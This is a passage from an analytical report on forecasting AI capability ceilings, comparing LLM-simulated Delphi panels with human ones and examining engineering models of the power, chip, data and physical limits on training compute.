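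Their main accuracy test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores. They hid one AI system's score, showed a panel of five personas the other scores and descriptions of the systems, and asked the panel to estimate it. The table shows the correlation between estimates and true scores, and the average error in percentage points. The last column shows the error from guessing the average of the other scores.

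| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, error 5.7 | 0.95, error 6.1 | error 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, error 4.5 | 0.98, error 4.9 | error 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, error 5.6 | 0.93, error 4.9 | error 16.7 |

Memory doesn't seem to explain this. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench scores without any context, the errors were about three to four times as large.

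To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into ten bins and averaged the gap between predicted and actual success rates, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. The average gaps ranged from 1.6 to 4.1 points. On the two small benchmarks, a perfectly calibrated panel could easily have had gaps that large by chance. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.6 points, so the gaps of 2.2 and 2.6 points there are small but real errors.

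These good results are weaker evidence for simulated Delphi than they look. The test used a single round, so it did not measure whether feedback helps. The BountyBench correlation also overstates the panels' skill, because the benchmark mixes three types of task with very different success rates, and predicting each task's result from the average for its type alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Within task types, the panels' correlation was about 0.71. On CyberGym, the largest calibration gap came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, which is the case that matters for forecasting a ceiling.

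The ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz rightly advise against reading them as calibrated intervals.

### Simulated panels against human ones

Simulated panels give probabilities close to those of human panels. In the December study, the estimates from five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. In the reproduction of the March pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed by almost 17 points. Agreement with group A isn't evidence of accuracy, since group B may have been right.

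Human and simulated experts disagree widely on open-ended quantities. Sonnet 4.5's estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones, and Murray and colleagues describe simulated experts as often more conservative. But Lorenz and Fritz found the reverse with Opus 4.1, a model from the same company. The table gives final medians for the most capable hypothetical model.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
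|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacking groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Both simulated panels listed the same constraints, such as law enforcement, but they differed over what it means for a model to "saturate the benchmark". In the first round, GPT-5.1's answers implied about 2.7 times as many attackers as without AI and Opus 4.1's implied about 18 times, a gap that the panels' written reasons don't explain.

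The simulated experts also handled the upper tail worse than people did. As the hypothetical model became more capable, the human panel's distribution for total harm grew a heavier tail, which makes sense because nobody has seen such a model in use. The simulated panel's distribution showed no clear pattern. In two of the nine scenarios, its estimates implied that criminals with current AI would do less damage than criminals without it. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. If damage follows a bell curve on a log scale and its 95th percentile is ten times its median, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the 95th percentile is only twice the same median, the mean is almost 60% lower.

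### Whether copies make independent errors

Averaging helps to the extent that errors differ. If each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

Averaging five experts' forecasts cuts the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, averaging five forecasts cuts it by 8% and averaging a thousand cuts it by 11%. So running more copies of one model is nearly useless if they share most of their errors.

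In the reproduction of the December study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. The feedback rounds had removed most of the variety that the personas were meant to supply but left the differences between models almost unchanged.

Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independence either. One question in the December study was about the average ransom. According to its briefing, the average payment was $550,000 and 30% of victims pay. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the human panel read it that way. But four of the five personas on each model, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

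The exceptions clearly show Delphi's pull towards the middle. The outlying persona on Opus 4.1 had answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was much higher than the rest, the persona lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate. The outlying persona on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing in the payment rate. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

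They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than by the final spread within a panel. That is sensible, but two models can make the same mistake, as they did on the ransom question. A few human experts are still needed, at least to catch misreadings.

### Whether short-range skill helps with ceilings

Language models have done fairly well on ordinary forecasting questions. *Scalable Delphi* reports that two groups had come close to the accuracy of human crowds by 2024, Halawi and colleagues with a system that looks up information and Schoenegger and colleagues by combining several models. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what current ones can do.

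These scores come from events that have already resolved, though, and a forecaster can do well on such events by knowing the news and the base rates. That knowledge is of little help in predicting the most compute anyone could assemble, or what a model far beyond today's benchmarks would do.

In Lorenz and Fritz's study, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted hidden benchmark scores almost equally well, but their estimates of the number of attackers at the top of the scale differed by a factor of six and a half. Choosing the model with the better forecasting record wouldn't have settled which estimate to believe.

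Lorenz and Fritz had similar trouble with long horizons when they repeated the 2018 ice-sheet panel. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding a few years of newer observations to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. Updating a panel this easily is useful, but nobody knows whether a few years of data should change a forecast for 2300 by that much, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it should.

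An organiser could use simulated panels to test the wording of a question about a ceiling before any expert sees it, and to find the quantities on which the models' estimates differ most. The human experts could then spend their time on those quantities instead of filling in 50 boxes a round.

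## Compute and hardware limits: engineering models with elicited inputs

Engineers measure many of the factors that determine the size of a training run, so an analyst can build a model and ask a panel only for the numbers she can't look up. A model of the feasible limit starts from the supply of power, chips and data, while a model of the physical limit starts from the energy a given kind of chip needs per operation.

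### From electricity to training compute

A watt is a joule per second, so

compute = power × time × operations per joule × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. One gigawatt for 90 days is 7.8 × 10¹⁵ joules. At 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule and 40% utilisation, it pays for about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Both assumptions can be checked against an actual training run. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 72 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the cluster could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of that maximum.

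An H100 draws up to 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, which gives 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Efficiency varies among newer sites. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. That is 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or about 1.3 × 10¹² after adding a fifth to the power for cooling and distribution. But Epoch AI reports that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had only about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026, which gives 6.4 × 10¹¹.

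The assumed 7 × 10¹¹ therefore fits New Carlisle but is about half the figure for Colossus 2, which could do almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. An H100 also does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a question about FLOP that doesn't specify the precision is ambiguous by a factor of two.

### How the uncertainty combines

Suppose the 90% ranges for power, duration and efficiency each span a factor of ten, which is one unit on a base-10 log scale. If the three are independent and normally distributed on that scale, the 90% range for their product is √3 units wide, a factor of about 54. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the range spans a factor of about 280, and with perfect correlation it spans a factor of 1,000.

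Some factors are negatively correlated. Epoch AI's model uses a correlation of −0.7 between training run length and growth in chip efficiency, because companies have less reason to cut a run short when chips are improving slowly. If two factors with that correlation each have a tenfold range, their product has only a sixfold range, compared with a 26-fold range if they were independent.

### The lowest of several constraints

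A training run needs power, chips and data all at once, so the feasible limit is the lowest of the limits that each would set. Taking the lowest reduces the estimate more than people tend to expect. If four independent constraints have the same median, the feasible limit exceeds that median only when all four do, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

The median of the limit is at the 16th percentile of each constraint. If each constraint has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale, the median limit is about a third of the constraints' shared median. If the constraints are perfectly correlated, the chance that the limit falls below the shared median returns to 50%.

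Workarounds have the opposite effect. A company can train on one campus or spread the run over several, so it can choose whichever allows more. If the two routes are independent and have the same median, at least one exceeds that median 75% of the time. Epoch AI's model takes the lower of the limits set by power and by the links between sites, then the higher of that result and the limit for a single campus.

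A panel should pool answers only from experts who answer the same question. Suppose a grid engineer correctly says that power will allow 10²⁹ FLOP, and a chip analyst correctly says that chips will allow 10³⁰. Averaging their answers on a log scale gives about 3 × 10²⁹, which is more than power will allow. The organiser should pool the grid engineers' answers on power and the chip analysts' answers on chips separately, then take the lower of the two results.

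### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

The most detailed public model of this kind is Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI concluded that they probably could, and that power would limit growth first, followed by chips.

| Constraint | Supply for the largest run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
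|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum delay per step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The model's central estimate for power starts with American data centres of all kinds, which had about 40 gigawatts of capacity and would have 90 by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts. Because AI gets only what other uses leave, the result is sensitive to errors in the total. If the total turned out to be 100 gigawatts instead of 90, AI would get 40 instead of 30, so an 11% error in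 total capacity would become a 33% error in the capacity left for AI.

The data range, by contrast, is wide because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, the fragments of text, or their equivalent in images and sound, that a model learns from. The study assumes 20 tokens per model parameter and six operations per parameter for every token, so D tokens support 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP. A fiftyfold range in tokens therefore becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. Much of the uncertainty about tokens comes from guesses about images. The study treats each image as worth 2 to 290 tokens of text, which Epoch AI calls "an extremely rough guess".

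Latency limits a training run no matter how many chips a company owns. Each batch of data has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the batches are processed one after another, so a run with more batches takes longer. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but only up to the size where they stop improving the training. Epoch AI assumed that this useful batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size. It calls the assumption speculative, and the assumption moves the limit by about a factor of ten.

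The model contains a good deal of expert judgement, all of it from one team. The team gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the inputs, based on evidence and its "own guesses and intuitions", and chose the correlations. Nobody tested the team on calibration questions or compared its percentiles with those of an independent panel. The inputs are published, so others can at least replace them.

The study's headline seems slightly too confident given its own ranges. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is in the middle of the range that power spread over many sites would allow. If the four main ranges are 80% intervals of bell curves on a log scale, and the constraints are independent, the chance that all four allow such a run is only about one in three. The study links growth in power to growth in chips, which raises the chance a little. Its inputs are also deliberately cautious, which may explain why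 the run is still described as likely.

Epoch AI cautiously based its limit on the growth that utilities and chipmakers expected, which is a forecast of what will happen rather than the most that could. When it assumed instead that TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips, would devote all its advanced factories to them, the chip range rose to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The study also left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Its ranges therefore fall somewhere between a forecast of the largest run and an estimate of the feasible limit.

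### The study's inputs in 2026

Two years later, several of the inputs can be compared with newer estimates, most of them also from Epoch AI.

| Input | 2024 study | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4 times a year | 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Largest campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026 |
| Growth in new chip compute | 1.9 to 2.9 times a year | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
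| Growth in chip energy efficiency | 28% a year | About 40% a year |
| Share of AI compute for the largest run | 16% to 40% | 20% to 30% for three companies together in 2025 |

(The study's figure for new chip compute combines 30% to 100% growth in the number of chips with 44% growth in their speed.)

Supply has grown at least as fast as the study expected. New Carlisle reached the low end of the study's campus range four years early. Epoch AI found that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 5 gigawatts in late 2028. The efficiency figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Over six years, an efficiency gain of 40% a year makes chips 7.5 times as efficient, compared with 4.4 times at 28% a year.

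Chips also look more plentiful. If one run could use 26% of the world's stock, a run with 100 million H100-equivalents, the study's median, would need a stock of about 385 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 385 million in about three and a half years, well before the end of 2030.

As a forecast, the study probably assumed that too much of that stock would be available for one run. It gave a single run about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports is the share that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used together in 2025. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* adds that companies split their computing power about equally between training, experiments and serving users. These figures are weaker evidence against the study as an estimate of the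 feasible limit, because a company that badly wanted a huge run could pause its other uses of compute for three months.

The study calculated that the H100s expected to ship in 2024, up to two million, could power a training run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In mid-2026 the largest known run was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of that, because no single developer owned all the chips.

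#### Forecasts that have resolved

When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the study's fourfold path had reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Grok 4's training compute. By July 2026 the path had risen to about 7 × 10²⁶, slightly above the largest known run. A larger run may exist, since companies don't have to disclose their training compute. The forecast has done well so far, but two years of growth are weak evidence about the remaining four.

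Extending the older hardware trend would have given too low a figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. Starting from Colossus 1's 100,000 H100s in September 2024, that trend gives about 740,000 by November 2026, half the capacity of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, growth in the record capacity for a single site had sped up to a doubling every seven months.

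Forecasts that relied on construction evidence came closer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it reached 1.5 million. The same page predicted that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026. Epoch AI's records show no capacity at Fairwater Wisconsin in late January and 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April.

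Those forecasts were easier because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Permit applications show most of the sites that will open within that time, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its tracker covers only 44% of the world's AI compute. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. The fourfold path needs about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, so Hyperion alone could support it. Growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would take almost 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and therefore a longer run, several sites or lower precision. Most of the sites that will matter for 2030 haven't been started.

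#### Where the trend has to bend

The two growth rates in the table can't both continue for long. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 15 million H100-equivalents could do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the stock doubles every year. It would go from 1% to 26% in less than five years and to 100% in under seven. Longer runs and lower precision would only delay this.

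*Slowdown After 2028* argues that the slowdown will come sooner, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, about when natural text runs out. If the slowdown started at the end of 2027, the largest runs at the end of 2030 would be roughly 30 times smaller than on the fivefold trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still judged that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy, changes in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why they might not, and data on past chip sales are of little use in predicting the last two.

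### Physical limits on efficiency

The minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit is

k_B T ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that reversible computations, which can run backwards because they lose no information, have no known classical limit on how little energy they use. The same paper calculated that processors would reach Landauer's bound within 18 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. But since 2000 the doubling time has been about 2.7 years, at which rate closing the same gap would take 31.

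Real chips will stop improving well short of that bound. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present technology, known as CMOS, could go. They added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. They assumed one charged wire per switch, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length and V is the voltage. They drew each input at random from a range and repeated the calculation many times.

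| Input | Range | Source of the low end | Source of the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Published theory | Published theory, widened |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier circuit, a tenth of it active | Judgement about overheads |
| Capacitance, C | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre | Judgement: a tenfold improvement | Today's chips |
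| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Smallest transistor in theory | Industry roadmap for 2037 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Judgement about what works outside a laboratory | Industry roadmap |

Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy rises with the square of the precision, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 on a base-10 log scale. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve on that scale, the 90% range for the remaining improvement runs from about 15-fold to 2,900-fold.

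The difference from Landauer's bound is large. If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits at the minimum energy, a joule would pay for 1.2 × 10¹⁹ of them, some 2,500 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate. (They give the bound as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, apparently having left out the ln 2, but the slip doesn't matter because their range for Q starts well above it.)

Nobody will reach either limit before 2030. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement on the H100's energy efficiency would take about 16 years, and the 90% range for the improvement corresponds to 8 to 24 years. If the whole site's efficiency improved 200-fold, running it at one gigawatt for 90 days would provide about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

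### What became of the semiconductor roadmaps

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) is the closest thing to a standing expert panel on hardware limits. Working groups from across the chip industry agreed on tables of projected chip characteristics up to 15 years ahead and revised them regularly.

The roadmap's record on clock speed is poor. Kahng (2002) reproduces the table from the 2001 edition, in which clock speed rises from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 5.6 in 2006 and 6.7 in 2007. In September 2006, Keast (2006) reported that speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years and that no processor had exceeded 4 gigahertz. The roadmap's figure for 2006 was therefore at least 40% too high. Keast attributes the stall to an insulating layer inside the transistor, which had become only three or four atomic layers thick by 2003 and couldn't get thinner. The 2007 edition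 cut the expected long-run growth in clock speed to about 8% a year.

Scoring these numbers as forecasts is not entirely fair. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) explains that the roadmap's committee agreed in July 2000 on "most aggressive" values for a few main quantities and used them to update the rest. A committee member quoted in *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) called the 2005 proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures. A target set for engineers to strive for will tend to be higher than the median of what they actually expect. An organiser who uses a roadmap's figure as "the expert view" should first find out whether it is a target or a median forecast.

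The roadmap's experts, who had missed one real limit, also overestimated leakage, the current that transistors waste even when they aren't switching. In editions from the early 2000s, they predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put it below 2%. Engineers had got around the predicted limit by widely adopting a new transistor design with far less leakage.

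The evidence is too thin for a verdict on the end of miniaturisation. The first American roadmap, from 1993, expected factories to use silicon wafers up to 400 millimetres across by 2007, but according to *Looking to the Future*, an online comparison, they were still using 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. That forecast failed, but it was about factories, so it is little evidence of how small transistors can get. The 2022 roadmap expects the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Ho and colleagues use 38 nanometres as the pessimistic end of their range and 2.5 as the optimistic end, so they clearly don't regard the roadmap's figure as a physical limit. The industry calls the process with 48-nanometre spacing "3 nanometre", so a question about when chips will reach some number of nanometres would need to specify the measurement.

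The roadmaps also gave single values without probabilities, as Ho and colleagues complain. The outcome would have been unremarkable if the 2001 panel had put a 90% range of 3 to 7 gigahertz around its figure of 5.6, but a serious failure if the range had been 5 to 6.

### Electricity forecasts

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030 and 12% by 2040, up from about 1% in 2025. The country generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so 7% would be about 33 gigawatts. That is close to the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity that Epoch AI had projected for 2030 in its study the year before.

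A simple trend gives a much higher number than the experts' 7%. If new chip compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power that AI needs grows by about 80% a year. Starting from 5 gigawatts, it would pass 90 gigawatts after five years, which is 19% of the 2023 total. The experts' figure implies growth of only about 48% a year.

Grid delays are decent reasons to expect less than the trend. New transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to complete, and new power plants have recently waited around five years to connect to the grid. But the country added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 a year, which is more than the roughly 17 a year the trend would need. The 7% forecast won't resolve until 2030, and it is a forecast of use; the panel wasn't asked for the most that the grid could supply.

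LEAP's panellists also forecast the capacity of the world's largest data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public expected 83. All three forecasts are within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, and the public's is within 10% of the experts', so it is hard to see what expertise contributed to the experts' median.

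### Whether experts add anything to the models

The case against asking experts is that simple models have matched or beaten them. Meng and colleagues found this for energy costs, and the 2022 tournament's forecasters didn't beat a trend rule. On compute, the panels' medians are close to public projections, and the most accurate forecasts came from counting buildings under construction. Experts who set targets as well as make forecasts, as the roadmap committee did, can make the estimate worse.

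But past growth doesn't show whether a ceiling is near. Clock speeds had risen for 35 years before they stalled, and extending the trend in 2001 would have been as wrong as the roadmap. The thickness of an insulating layer was a reason to expect the stall, but it didn't appear in any chart of past speeds. The roadmap shows only that engineers who know of such reasons don't always include them in their forecasts, at least when nobody asks them what could stop the trend or how likely that is.

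The engineering models rely on expert judgement, so they don't really compete with it either. Someone has to estimate how many tokens an image is worth, how large a batch can usefully get and what share of the chips one company can obtain. In practice, these inputs can be the modelling team's own guesses or a structured panel's estimates. It is reasonable to hope that the panel's estimates would be better, but nobody has compared the two on compute.

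A panel's time is best used on the inputs that contribute most of the uncertainty, which the analyst can calculate in advance. In Ho and colleagues' formula for the wires, if the inputs are independent, the number of wires charged per operation accounts for about 45% of the variance on the log scale, voltage for 27%, wire length for 16% and capacitance for 11%. Half an hour discussing with chip designers how much overhead an operation needs would therefore improve the estimate more than a day on new insulating materials.

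Experts could also judge whether the model omits anything important. The calculated limit will be too high if the model omits a constraint and too low if it omits a workaround. Epoch AI's study excluded investors' willingness to pay, new power stations beyond existing forecasts, and AI-generated training data. An organiser could show the panel the finished model and ask each expert privately how likely it is that an omitted factor would change the limit by more than a factor of three, in which direction, and why.
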